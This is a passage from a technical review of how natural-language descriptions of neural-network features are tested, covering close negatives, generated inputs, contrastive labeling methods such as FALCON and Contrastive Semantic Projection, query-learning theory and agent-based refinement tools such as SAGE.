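The choice of negatives can also affect conclusions about how to train SAEs. The study's main proposal is to remove one dominant direction from the model's internal state before training. Among the 100 most important features of each SAE, this raised detection scores against random negatives in six of the eight models, whichever language model wrote the descriptions. The gain was slight in Gemma-2-9B. In the other five, it averaged 0.20 against random negatives and 0.14 against close ones when Qwen wrote the descriptions, and 0.08 and 0.02 when Mistral did. A researcher who had used only random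 negatives would have overestimated how much easier the new features were to describe.

Lower scores on close negatives don't prove that a description is too broad. The scorer may misjudge a close case even when the description is correct, since a text about a dog on a porch is harder to classify as "indoors" or not than a text about tax law. Feature absorption could also lower the scores. Chanin and colleagues found a "short" feature whose direction partly overlaps with that of the "starts with S" feature, so a search for neighbouring features could pick out exactly the texts on which the "starts with S" feature is wrongly inactive. The description "words that begin with S" would then lose points because of a gap in the feature, even though no other brief phrase would describe the feature better.

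### Writing text from the description

Researchers can have a language model write texts that fit a description, instead of looking for existing ones, and then run the network on them. EleutherAI asked for ten sentences per description and found that, for a significant fraction of descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature. This method tests texts that the description covers, whereas detection with random negatives includes few of them.

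Checking whether a feature activates on new texts that fit its description works well for detecting descriptions that are far too broad. *SAEExplainer* includes a feature described as "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAGE* (2025) reports a feature of the language model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia labelled as English negative contractions using "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" but responded to "can't".

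Puri and colleagues measure clarity in this way in their evaluation method, FADE. They compare activations on the generated texts with activations on random texts from a corpus and calculate

clarity = |2 × P(generated text activates more than random text) − 1|,

so 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by a lower activation.

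Scores of this kind are biased towards narrow descriptions. Suppose the pets feature activates on 1 text in 1,000 and the description is "dog". Every generated text about dogs activates the feature strongly, and 99.9% of random texts don't activate it at all, so clarity is at least 0.998. "Pet" can hardly score higher. The test doesn't detect that "dog" leaves out cats, because the language model writes about dogs and the few cat texts in the random sample have almost no effect. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias across scores that use generated inputs. Such scores fail the missing-labels test because nobody has recorded which corpus texts fit the description, so recall can't be calculated.

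FADE therefore adds two measures that use corpus texts. A language model rates texts from the top of the activation range and from lower levels as expressing the concept clearly, partially or not at all, and Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining two groups. Purity measures how consistently the most strongly activating texts express the concept. Puri and colleagues calculate it as an average precision, treating the feature as a detector of the concept. Their "precision" is therefore the share of activating texts that fit the description, which is the description's recall.

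Like detection with random negatives, these measures can miss a description that is too broad. The description "belt" for the expression "under someone's belt" has low clarity but scores well on both measures, because few texts with weak activations are likely to mention belts of any kind.

### Using both kinds of score

Corpus texts that activate the feature can expose a description that is too narrow, and generated texts can expose one that is too broad. Together they also indicate what to change:

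| Do activating texts fit the description? | Do generated texts activate the feature? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly | Mostly | None detected |
| Mostly | Rarely | Too broad |
| Rarely | Mostly | Too narrow, or only one meaning of a polysemantic feature |
| Rarely | Rarely | Wrong property |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* combined the two in this way.

Selecting descriptions by a single score can worsen the opposite error, in which a description is too narrow. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons from an explainer that its developers had trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Low purity is a failure of recall, which is surprising here because simulation scoring usually doesn't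 penalize broad descriptions much. They attribute it to the explainer's training. When they wrote their own descriptions for the same neurons, clarity was slightly lower, but responsiveness and purity were much higher.

A poor result on generated texts may also come from the feature, since Tian and colleagues found features that are often inactive on texts closely resembling their activating examples. A good result is inconclusive too, because it depends on which texts the language model generates. If only 5% of its texts about animals are about animals that aren't pets, there is a 60% chance that all ten texts generated for the description "animal" will activate the pets feature. A researcher can avoid this problem by deliberately including animals that aren't pets, such as a wolf, a bear and a pigeon.

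## Adding similar inputs that do not activate the feature

Similar inputs that do not activate the feature can show that an explainer's description is too broad. An explainer given these inputs before it writes the description may avoid the mistake. Some explainers already receive inactive inputs, but usually random ones. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) label SAE features by showing a language model ten random activating phrases and ten random inactive ones. For a rare feature, the random inactive phrases rule out little more than the description "any text".

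The alternative is to search a corpus for close negatives, usually in three steps:

1. Convert every input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar inputs have similar embeddings.
2. For each positive example, find the most similar input on which the feature is inactive or only weakly active.
3. Compare the two groups, and look for something the positives share and the negatives lack.

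### Deleting the words that negatives share

The approach goes back to FALCON, which Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (2023). FALCON describes a feature of a vision network with a few keywords. It takes the images that activate the feature most strongly and crops them to the regions responsible for the activation. It then uses CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings, to match each crop to five captions from a large collection. Words score highly if they appear in well-matched captions for many of the images.

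One feature activated on komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), which would fit a white poodle equally well. The words "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" scored lower, between 0.29 and 0.16.

To find close negatives, FALCON uses the other features of the network under study as the embedding. An image x qualifies if

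hᵢ(x) < ε and h₋ᵢ(x) · μ ≥ 0.7,

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of the feature, ε is its average activation, h₋ᵢ(x) lists the activations of all the other features, and μ is the average of that list over the positive images. In other words, the rest of the network responds to x much as it does to the positives, but this feature does not. The captions for these images also contained "dog" and "white", so FALCON deleted both words and kept the other four. For another feature, the negatives were similar vehicles, and the words that remained included "ambulance" and "side".

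Kalibhat and colleagues asked people to compare FALCON's keywords with the output of two earlier methods for 115 features, and participants chose FALCON's 86% of the time. However, they had to pick the words that best fitted the activating images but not the weakly activating ones, and FALCON had used those same weakly activating images to filter its words. The result is weak evidence of how well the keywords predict activations on new images.

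FALCON also works for only a minority of single features. About 20% of features had more than ten strongly activating images, and for some of those, the images had nothing visible in common. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore turned to groups of features that activate together. For one of the groups they illustrate, the search found no close negatives.

A more basic problem with deleting words is that a property found in a close negative may still be necessary to activate the feature, even though it is not enough on its own. For the feature that activates on "dog and indoors", the ideal negatives were "The old cat slept indoors" and "The old dog slept outside", because together they rule out every other description. FALCON's rule would delete "indoors" because it appears in the first sentence and "dog" because it appears in the second, leaving nothing. The komondor feature does not have this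 problem because the word "komondor" already implies a dog.

### Retrieving negatives for text

*Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's Delphi software, describes a version for language models. A small embedding model represents the excerpts, and a similarity search finds inactive ones that are close in meaning to the activating ones. Delphi's "contrastive explainer" then puts both kinds in a single prompt, with up to 15 activating excerpts and 5 inactive ones in the documented example. The aim is to make the explainer less likely to name properties that inactive texts share. (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead finds close negatives through features with similar directions, but only the scorer sees them.)

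The most useful kind of similarity depends on which descriptions of the feature are still in contention. For the feature that activates on "pitch" in texts about baseball, the inactive excerpts closest in meaning are likely to be other texts about baseball. These are evidence against "baseball terms", but so are the inactive tokens in the activating excerpts. They don't rule out "the word 'pitch' in any context", because that takes a text about singing or sales, which is far from baseball in meaning. A search for inactive excerpts that contain the same word would find one more easily. If the search runs before the explainer has proposed any descriptions, it can't be tailored to them.

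### Contrastive Semantic Projection

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) uses close negatives at two separate stages of labeling single features in vision networks. First, a model that takes images as input proposes candidate labels. Then an automatic rule chooses from these candidates and a standard list of labels.

Both stages use the same selection rule. For each of the most strongly activating images x⁺, the close negative is

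x⁻ = the image x most similar to x⁺ among those with a(x) < μ,

where a(x) is the activation, μ is its average over the dataset, and similarity is the inner product of CLIP embeddings. For a typical SAE feature, which is zero on most images, an image below the average is usually inactive. For an ordinary neuron, it may still be moderately active, so the "negative" may be a weak positive.

#### Proposing labels

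Bouanani and colleagues showed the proposing model a grid of nine activating images and asked for three concepts, each at most four words long, shared by all the images. In the contrastive version, they added a second grid of the nine matching negatives and asked for concepts present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second.

The test covered the 200 SAE features with the highest average activation and produced 600 labels per run. On average, 390 of these labels were distinct with positives alone, compared with 529 when negatives were added. The average label length also grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. One feature activated on pictures of women in varied settings, and its negatives mostly showed men. The labels made with negatives consistently mentioned women, whereas some of the labels from positives alone described what the people were doing.

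More varied labels are not necessarily more accurate, since an explainer could also produce them by being too specific. Better evidence is that, on real images, labels from the contrastive prompt correlated significantly better with the features' activations for all but one of the models that proposed labels. The largest improvement was over 18%.

#### Choosing a label

The rule for choosing a label builds on SemanticLens, which averages the embeddings of a feature's top images and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the average. If the top images show cats in cartons, the cats strongly influence the average, so SemanticLens may choose "cat" even if the feature responds to cartons.

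Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) first removes some of what each positive shares with its negative. If p and n are their embeddings, both scaled to length 1, it replaces p with

v = p − γ⟨p, n⟩n.

Here ⟨p, n⟩ is the similarity of the two embeddings, so ⟨p, n⟩n is the part of p that points in the direction of n. The strength parameter γ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes that part completely. CSP adds up the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label most similar to the sum.

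Suppose the embedding of a picture of a cat in a carton is 0.6 × carton + 0.8 × cat, where "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the negative is a picture of a cat alone. Before the projection, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. With γ = 1, the projection removes the cat component, so "cat" scores 0 and "carton" still scores 0.6.

A real SAE feature activated on spider webs. Almost all its top images also contained a spider, so the other methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", which did not activate the feature strongly. The close negatives showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP chose "spider web". Here, one positive was also enough to rule out "spider", because the image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web without a spider, but averaging it with the others obscured this.

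Negatives sometimes led to a broader label. A ResNet-101 feature activated on natural scenes with many trees, and its negatives were scenes with grass, mountains or snow. CSP chose "cedar of Lebanon" from candidates proposed using positives alone, but "natural forest setting" from contrastive candidates. The broader label activated the feature more than three times as strongly.

#### How much the negatives helped

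Bouanani and colleagues compared labels by making pictures of each chosen label with an image generator and measuring the feature's average activation on them. The table gives this as a percentage of the feature's maximum activation on real images, averaged over 200 features per row. The standard labels are the names of ImageNet-21k's object categories, and CSP uses γ = 1.

| Features | SemanticLens, standard labels | CSP, standard labels | CSP, plus candidates from positives | CSP, plus contrastive candidates |
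|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| TopK SAE | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard SAE | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Averaged over all the selection rules tested, adding candidate labels written from positives alone raised the activation by 8.01% relative to the standard labels, and adding contrastive candidates raised it by 10.26%. Most of the gain therefore came from having labels written for the feature, with or without negatives. Negatives made more difference in choosing a label, where CSP averaged 14% above SemanticLens.

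How a method uses the negatives also matters. Subtracting their average embedding from that of the positives, without pairing each positive with a negative, gave 28.4 for ResNet-50 and 52.4 for the TopK SAE with standard labels, little better than SemanticLens, which uses no negatives.

Like other scores based on generated inputs, this one can't show that a label is too narrow. Bouanani and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between how well each label matched real images and how strongly those images activated the feature. With contrastive candidates, CSP averaged 0.257 and SemanticLens 0.248. The best method, Linear Explanations, scored 0.283 without retrieving close negatives. It fits labels to activations across the whole dataset, so it uses inactive images as well as active ones. Bouanani and colleagues note that it has an advantage on this score because its training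 closely matches it.

### When the negatives share part of the concept

One feature in the TopK SAE activated on elephants. Methods that used only positives labelled it correctly, but CSP with γ = 1 chose "elephant tree", a plant. The close negatives were other animals from the same habitat, so CSP removed the property they shared with the positives, being an animal, even though it is part of what "elephant" means. The remainder was closer to a plant with "elephant" in its name. Bouanani and colleagues call this over-projection. With γ = 0.5, CSP chose "African elephant".

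The same formula can correct one label and make another worse. Suppose the embeddings of an elephant picture and of the word "elephant" are both 0.8 × animal + 0.6 × e, where e is what distinguishes elephants from other animals. Suppose also that the embedding of "elephant tree" contains 0.7 × e, with the rest about plants, and that the negative's embedding is animal alone. The table gives each label's score, with the carton example for comparison.

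| Feature | Label | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | cat | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Carton | carton | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Elephant | elephant | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Elephant | elephant tree | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Half strength corrects the carton label without spoiling the elephant label. But these numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable rule for setting γ in advance. The activation on generated images rose steadily up to γ = 1 for ResNet-50 features, but peaked at γ = 0.9 for the TopK SAE.

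#### A test on skin lesions

Over-projection was a greater problem in medical images. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features from a model for detecting skin cancer, using a dataset of about 25,000 pictures of skin lesions. The standard list contained only eight diagnoses, so they had GPT-5.2 propose more specific candidates. Because they had no suitable image generator, they scored candidates only by correlation with activations on real images.

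Here the contrastive candidates helped much more than they had with everyday images. Averaged over the choosing rules, they raised the correlation by 35.42%, compared with 12.72% for candidates from positives alone. For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken and also applies to the negatives. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

But CSP at full strength did poorly at choosing among the labels:

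| Choosing rule | Eight diagnoses | Plus candidates from positives | Plus contrastive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Bouanani and colleagues attribute the weak results at γ = 1 to the high average similarity between the positives and negatives, which was 0.96. At that similarity, full projection (γ = 1) leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, while γ = 0.5 leaves one 56% as long. When so little of the vector remains, small accidental differences between two pictures can determine the label.

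### What makes a negative useful

If a method subtracts negative examples from positive ones, each negative should share the properties that merely accompany the trigger but contain no part of the trigger itself. A picture of a cat without a carton works if the feature responds to cartons. If the feature responds only to cats in cartons, that picture contains half of the trigger, and subtracting it favours the explanation "carton", which is too broad.

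When the trigger has several parts, no very close negative can meet the condition, because an input that lacks all of the parts no longer resembles the positives. Using negatives that lack different parts, such as cats without cartons and cartons without cats, partly helps, since the subtraction then doesn't always favour the same part. But the nearest neighbours of the positives may all be of one kind, as they were for the elephant feature.

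Eliminating whole descriptions avoids the problem. A picture of a cat alone rules out "cat" but leaves both "carton" and "cat in carton", and a picture of an empty carton then rules out "carton". The best negatives for elimination contain most of the trigger, because a close negative rules out more descriptions than a distant one. An explainer that reads both groups can work this way if it is instructed to find a description that, as a whole, fits every positive and no negative. In Bouanani and colleagues' main illustration, the contrastive prompt produced "cat in carton" as a candidate.

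Elimination still depends on correct negatives. If feature absorption stops a "starts with S" feature from activating on "short", a search for similar inactive tokens may well return "short". The explainer would then have to reject a good description or add an exception to it. The corpus must also contain close negatives, and Bouanani and colleagues warn that small or specialised datasets may not.

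### Pairs without a direction

Learning theory offers a way to separate the value of seeing a contrast from the value of knowing which input is positive. Li and colleagues study a learner that receives a stream of pairs, each with one input that belongs to the target and one that doesn't. The learner isn't told which is which. Every member of the target appears in some pair, but some non-members may never appear.

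Hiding which input in each pair activates the feature can make an easy problem impossible. Suppose the only candidate descriptions are "dog" and "cat", and no input fits both. A single positive example would show which description is correct. But if every pair consists of a text about a dog and a text about a cat, both descriptions fit every pair, and the learner can never choose between them. It can't even safely produce a new positive example, because no text is positive under both descriptions.

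The hidden direction can also come with an advantage over positive examples when some of the data are wrong. Take the class that contains "any surname except s" for each surname s. With positive examples alone, a single error makes this class unidentifiable. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair must contain the exception, since it is the only negative. Suppose the exception is Smith and the third of these pairs is wrong:

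- Smith, Jones
- Smith, Patel
- Jones, Garcia
- Smith, Garcia
- Smith, Lee

The learner counts how many pairs each surname is missing from and names the one with the lowest count. Smith is missing from one pair, Jones and Garcia from three each, and Patel and Lee from four each. As the stream continues, Smith's count cannot exceed the number of wrong pairs, while every other surname's count grows without limit. The rule therefore works for any finite number of errors and doesn't require that number as an input.

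#### Which classes are identifiable from pairs

Li and colleagues characterise the identifiable classes exactly, leaving aside descriptions that cover nothing or everything, for which no pair exists. If all the pairs are correct, a class is identifiable if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every description has a tell-tale set, as in Angluin's theorem for positive examples.
- Any two descriptions, neither of which contains the other, have at least one input in common and together cover every possible input.

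The second condition is very hard to meet. "Pet" and "brown animal" overlap, but neither covers a bridge. A pair made up of a brown dog and a bridge is consistent with both descriptions, because the dog fits both and the bridge fits neither. A white cat paired with a brown bear is also consistent with both, because the cat fits only "pet" and the bear fits only "brown animal". Every pet and every brown animal can appear in a pair of one of these two kinds, so the stream may never distinguish the descriptions. An SAE feature typically activates on a tiny share of inputs, so two plausible descriptions of it will almost never cover all inputs between them. Pairs without a direction would therefore be nearly useless for choosing between descriptions that merely overlap.

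If up to k pairs may be wrong, both conditions become stricter. Descriptions that merely overlap must share at least 2k + 1 inputs, and any strictly smaller description must miss at least 2k + 1 members of the tell-tale set. The factor of two arises because each revealing input forces a pair that contradicts one of the two descriptions, and an adversary can choose which. With k errors allowed under each description, the adversary can split the contradictions from 2k such inputs evenly, so that neither description is ruled out. If the number of errors may grow without limit, however slowly, the learner can't reliably distinguish any two descriptions.

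When the data are correct, every class that is identifiable from these pairs is also identifiable from positive examples, but not the other way round. When the data may contain errors, neither kind of data is better for every class, as the surname example shows.

#### Restoring the direction

A researcher who retrieves a close negative has measured the feature's activation on both inputs, and so knows which one activates it. Each pair then provides a positive and a negative example, which is stronger evidence than the learner in this model receives. The first pair separates "dog" from "cat", and the white cat and the brown bear separate "pet" from "brown animal". The researcher loses nothing by knowing which input activates the feature, because they can always ignore this and count missing surnames as before.

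Li and colleagues show that little information is missing when we know that the two inputs in each pair have different labels but not which one is positive. If a and b have different labels, and so do b and c, then a and c must have the same label. Measuring the activation on any one input in a connected chain of pairs therefore determines all the labels in that chain.

Even when the direction is known, the search can rule out a description that covers the whole target and more only if it returns at least one inactive input that the description covers. Any wolf, bear or pigeon rules out "animal" for the pets feature, but only Smith rules out "any surname" for a feature that activates on every surname except Smith.

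## Testing descriptions with constructed and edited inputs

A search for close negatives can return only what the corpus contains. If no text in the corpus mentions a wolf, the search can't find a wolf example that would count against the description "animal". But researchers can run a feature on any input, so they can write a sentence about a wolf and measure the activation. An explainer that can do the same isn't limited to the examples it is given, and how much it learns depends on how well it chooses its tests.

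### Asking about one input or a whole description

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that ask questions instead of waiting for examples. In a membership query, the learner names one input and finds out whether the target contains it. For a feature, we can answer a membership query by running the network on a text and comparing the feature's activation with a threshold. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole description. If the description is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, an input that the description or the target covers, but not both.

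Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real feature, because that would require knowing all the inputs that activate it. Angluin suggests checking the description on random labelled inputs instead. This is slow for rare features: in the earlier example, it took about 330 random texts to expose a description with 10% precision.

Angluin also considers two narrower questions. With a superset query, a learner asks whether the description covers the whole target, which for a feature means perfect recall. With a subset query, it asks whether everything the description covers belongs to the target, which means perfect precision. *A theory of formal synthesis via inductive learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2017) cites a result by Lange and Zilles that a learner in Gold's model can identify from positive examples alone whatever a learner can identify with superset queries. By the same result, subset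 queries make it possible to learn some classes that positive examples alone can't identify.

### How many tests it takes

A membership query has two possible answers, so no query is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining descriptions. Choosing among n descriptions therefore takes at least log₂ n queries in the worst case. Rounded up, that many queries are enough if the learner can always find an input that half of the remaining descriptions cover. A million descriptions then take 20 queries, and 10²⁰ take 67.

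The language of 256 descriptions allows such even splits once the learner has one positive example. After "The old dog slept indoors", 16 descriptions remain, and the learner can change one word at a time:

| Test sentence | Feature active? | Conclusion | Descriptions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young dog slept indoors | yes | "old" is not required | 8 |
| The old cat slept indoors | no | "dog" is required | 4 |
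| The old dog ate indoors | yes | "slept" is not required | 2 |
| The old dog slept outside | no | "indoors" is required | 1 |

Four tests identify "dog and indoors", whereas all nine positive examples together left four candidates.

Without the positive example, the learner may need 80 tests. The language includes 81 descriptions that require all four words, each of which covers a single sentence. If the target is one of these, each inactive result rules out only one of them. Angluin proves that N descriptions of this kind require N − 1 queries in the worst case, even if the learner may also propose whole descriptions from the list. In this case, a single positive example would identify the target. Positive examples and tests therefore complement each other, since the examples show where the feature is active and the tests show how far the activity extends.

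Neither positive examples nor tests on chosen inputs help much in finding a lone exception. If a feature activates on all but one of N surnames, finding the exception may take N − 1 positive examples or N − 1 tests. With an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. One such query would reveal the exception, because it is the only counterexample to "any surname". Angluin describes a general strategy that uses equivalence queries. The learner proposes the set of inputs that more than half of the remaining descriptions cover, so any counterexample contradicts at least half of them. The strategy needs at most about log₂ N queries, but it also needs someone who can supply the counterexamples.

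If an exception consists of a single token, testing every token may be feasible. A researcher could put each of a model's 50,000 tokens into the same short sentence and measure the feature on all of them. This should reveal, for example, that a "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". If the exception depends on a combination of two tokens, there are 2.5 billion cases to try.

#### Confirming that there is no exception

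Recent theoretical work describes the limits of testing more precisely. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study Kleinberg and Mullainathan's task, in which a learner has to produce new members of the target without having to identify it. In each round, the learner sees one more positive example and may ask whether one item of its choice belongs to the target. They ask whether the learner can eventually settle on one infinite set of valid outputs (stability), and whether it can ever prove from its evidence that its outputs are valid (certifiability).

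Suppose there are infinitely many surnames, and a class of descriptions contains "any surname" and, for each surname s, "any surname except s". From positive examples alone, a learner can produce valid surnames but can't settle on a fixed set of them. It can settle on one if it can also query whether a given surname activates the feature. It numbers the surnames, outputs the odd-numbered ones and tests these one after another. If it finds an inactive one, it switches permanently to the even-numbered surnames, which must all be valid because there is at most one exception. Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with queries, any class that allows valid generation also allows stable generation, in which the learner settles on a fixed set.

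Certifiability is harder to achieve. It requires that every target have a finite set of positive and negative examples such that all the descriptions that fit them share infinitely many inputs. If exactly one surname is known to be an exception, finding that "Smith" doesn't activate the feature proves that all other surnames do. But if there may be no exception and the feature responds to every surname, any untested surname could still be the exception. The remaining descriptions then agree only on the surnames already seen, so the learner can't certify any new one. Mansouri and colleagues also show that some classes are identifiable from positive examples but don't allow certification with queries. No finite number of successful tests can prove that an open-ended description has no exceptions, although one well-chosen test can refute a description that is too broad.

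### Inputs on which two descriptions disagree

Programmers face a similar problem when they want to know what a piece of software does but can't read it. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built a system that assembles short programs from a library of components, and used it to work out what deliberately obscured malicious code computes. An analyst can run such code on any input, just as a researcher can run a feature. Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, sets out the loop:

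1. Find a program that fits all the input-output pairs collected so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits them, and for an input on which the two give different outputs. This is a distinguishing input.
3. Run the unknown code on that input, record the output, and start again.
4. If no second program exists, check the remaining one separately, because the library may be unable to express the correct program.

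In Samanta's running example, the unknown code marks the rightmost zero in a binary number, so it turns 00100101 into 00000010. A program that always prints 00000010 also fits this pair. The input 00100000 distinguishes the two programs, because the correct output is 00000001.

For the pets feature, a wolf is an input that distinguishes between the descriptions "pet" and "animal". If it activates the feature, "pet" is wrong, and otherwise "animal" is wrong.

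With more candidates, some distinguishing inputs are better than others. Suppose a dog and a cat have left "pet", "mammal", "carnivore" and "animal":

| Test input | Descriptions that cover it | Left if active | Left if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | mammal, carnivore, animal | 3 | 1 |
| goldfish | pet, animal | 2 | 2 |
| sheep | mammal, animal | 2 | 2 |
| pigeon | animal | 1 | 3 |

A demonstration page from the Technion, an Israeli university, recommends testing the input that eliminates the most candidates. This advice can mislead when the answer is yes or no, because the number eliminated may depend on the answer. A wolf eliminates three descriptions if the feature is inactive on it but only one if the feature is active, while a goldfish eliminates two either way. If all four descriptions are equally plausible, finding the right one takes two tests when the goldfish is tested first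 and an average of 2.25 when the wolf is. The wolf is the better first test if the description "pet" has a probability above 40% and the other three are equally likely.

A description can win such a comparison and still be wrong. If "pet" and "animal" are the only candidates and the feature actually responds to carnivores, the wolf will activate it and we will keep "animal", which is also wrong. Jha and colleagues could use an automatic solver to search their whole language for a rival program. No solver does this for English, so a language model has to propose the rival description. If it fails to, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

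### Changing one element at a time

The four tests of "dog and indoors" used counterfactual pairs that differed in one word, so any change in the activation had to come from that word. The same method has exposed errors in real descriptions. For example, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* replaced adjectives that describe small changes with their opposites and found that a neuron was about equally active. EleutherAI has proposed replacing activating words with synonyms that don't activate the feature, to test whether a description that names a group of words is too broad. It has also suggested having a language model rewrite the surrounding text, to test whether a description depends too much on context.

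Single edits can miss a trigger if a text contains more than one. Suppose a feature activates on sentences with "cat" or "dog", and the example is "The cat and the dog slept". Removing either word alone has no effect because the other remains, so testing each edit separately would suggest that neither word matters.

An algorithm of Angluin's, which builds on one by Leslie Valiant, avoids this by making its deletions cumulative. Applied to words, it works as follows:

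1. Take an activating text that the current description doesn't cover.
2. Delete a word. If the feature stays active, leave the word out, and otherwise put it back.
3. Do this for every word. What remains is a minimal trigger, since removing any part of it would silence the feature.
4. Add this trigger to the description with "or", and return to step 1.

In the example, the algorithm removes "cat" first and doesn't put it back, so it finds the trigger "dog". A later text mentions a cat but no dog, so the algorithm expands the description to "dog or cat". With m triggers and n possible words, the algorithm needs at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries.

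This is promising for polysemantic features, because every trigger in the description has passed the tests, so the description can only be too narrow. The counterexamples that correct it are all positive, and a collection of activating excerpts can supply them. Angluin proves that these counterexamples are necessary. Without them, a learner that finds out only whether its description is right or wrong may need at least 2^(n/2) − 1 queries for some targets of this form.

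The guarantee assumes that adding a word never turns the feature off. SAE features can violate this assumption because they compete with other features. The algorithm also lists triggers as individual words, so someone still has to decide whether "dog or cat" means only those two words or pets in general.

### What edits can get wrong

An edit to one word usually changes more than one property. Replacing "cat" with "lynx" turns a pet into a wild animal, but it also replaces a common word with a rare one. If the activation disappears, either change could be responsible. Two more words separate them:

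| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | cat | budgerigar |
| Wild animal | bear | lynx |

A feature that responds to pets should be active on the words in the top row, and one that responds to common words should be active on those in the left column. The words also differ in other ways (a budgerigar is a bird, for example), so a careful researcher would use several words for each cell.

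Edited text may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. Few texts mention a bear asleep on a sofa. The activation on such a sentence is part of the feature's behavior, but it may be a poor guide to ordinary text. A description could fail on strange sentences and still be right about nearly all real ones. OpenAI cautioned in 2023 that its descriptions captured only correlations and might do very poorly on text from a different distribution. Putting the bear in a den makes the sentence more natural, but then the edit has changed two things. Angluin noticed the same difficulty with medical images, where a learner may know which property to test but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that has it.

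One negative result can also count too heavily against a description. The "starts with S" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied stops activating when "small" is changed to "short". A researcher who tried only this pair would reject a description that is right for most words. Trying 20 other words would show that "short" is an exception.

Whether an edit appears to turn a feature off can depend on the threshold for counting it as active, so it is better to record its activation on both the original and the edited input than to record only whether it turned off.

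### Language models that test their own descriptions

OpenAI's 2023 project already included such tests. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the results. OpenAI reported that this improved the scores. Those scores mostly rewarded recall, so narrowing an overly broad description would have raised them little, even if the description became more accurate. Ma and colleagues later made repeated revision a central part of their explainer.

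*SAGE* (the name stands for "SAE Agentic Explainer") turns the revision step into a series of experiments. GPT-5 plays every role. It reads a feature's ten strongest excerpts and proposes several descriptions, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature. For each description it writes a test text, receives the activations and chooses one of four responses:

- accept the description, if the text activates the feature as predicted
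- reject it, if repeated tests fail
- refine it, if the prediction was partly right
- keep it for now but write a different test, if the result contradicts the prediction and the reason is unclear

A final review can ask for more tests before GPT-5 combines the accepted descriptions. Because several can survive, the method can describe polysemantic features.

The tests narrowed many of the labels on Neuronpedia. Besides the feature for "can't", SAGE examined one in Gemma-2-2B whose label was about synchronisation between parallel processes in software, especially locks. The feature activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door." This result rules out the description "the word 'lock'", just as inactivity on a text about a singer's pitch would rule out "the word 'pitch'" for the baseball feature. Another feature's description became a list that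 includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The list fits the test results, but it is hard to know whether it is complete.

SAGE used two scores to compare its descriptions with Neuronpedia's. Generative accuracy is the share of new texts written from the description that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on excerpts that weren't given to the explainer. The table averages the scores over four layers per model, with ten features from each layer.

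| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled. Some of that improvement was likely, because this score favours narrow descriptions and SAGE had refined its descriptions with the same kind of test. Predictive accuracy is a more useful check, because it should have fallen on unseen excerpts if the descriptions had become much too narrow. It rose slightly. The tests therefore seem to have narrowed descriptions that were too broad without much loss of recall, though 40 features per model is a small sample.

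### An agent against human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result. After their audit of 50 features, they built an agent to correct the faults they had found. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and could look up excerpts at every level of activation, measure the feature on texts of its own, and score its drafts. It had four kinds of test:

- Positive tests are new texts that should activate the feature.
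- Negative tests are texts that should not. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos, which helped show that the feature was about recorded evidence.
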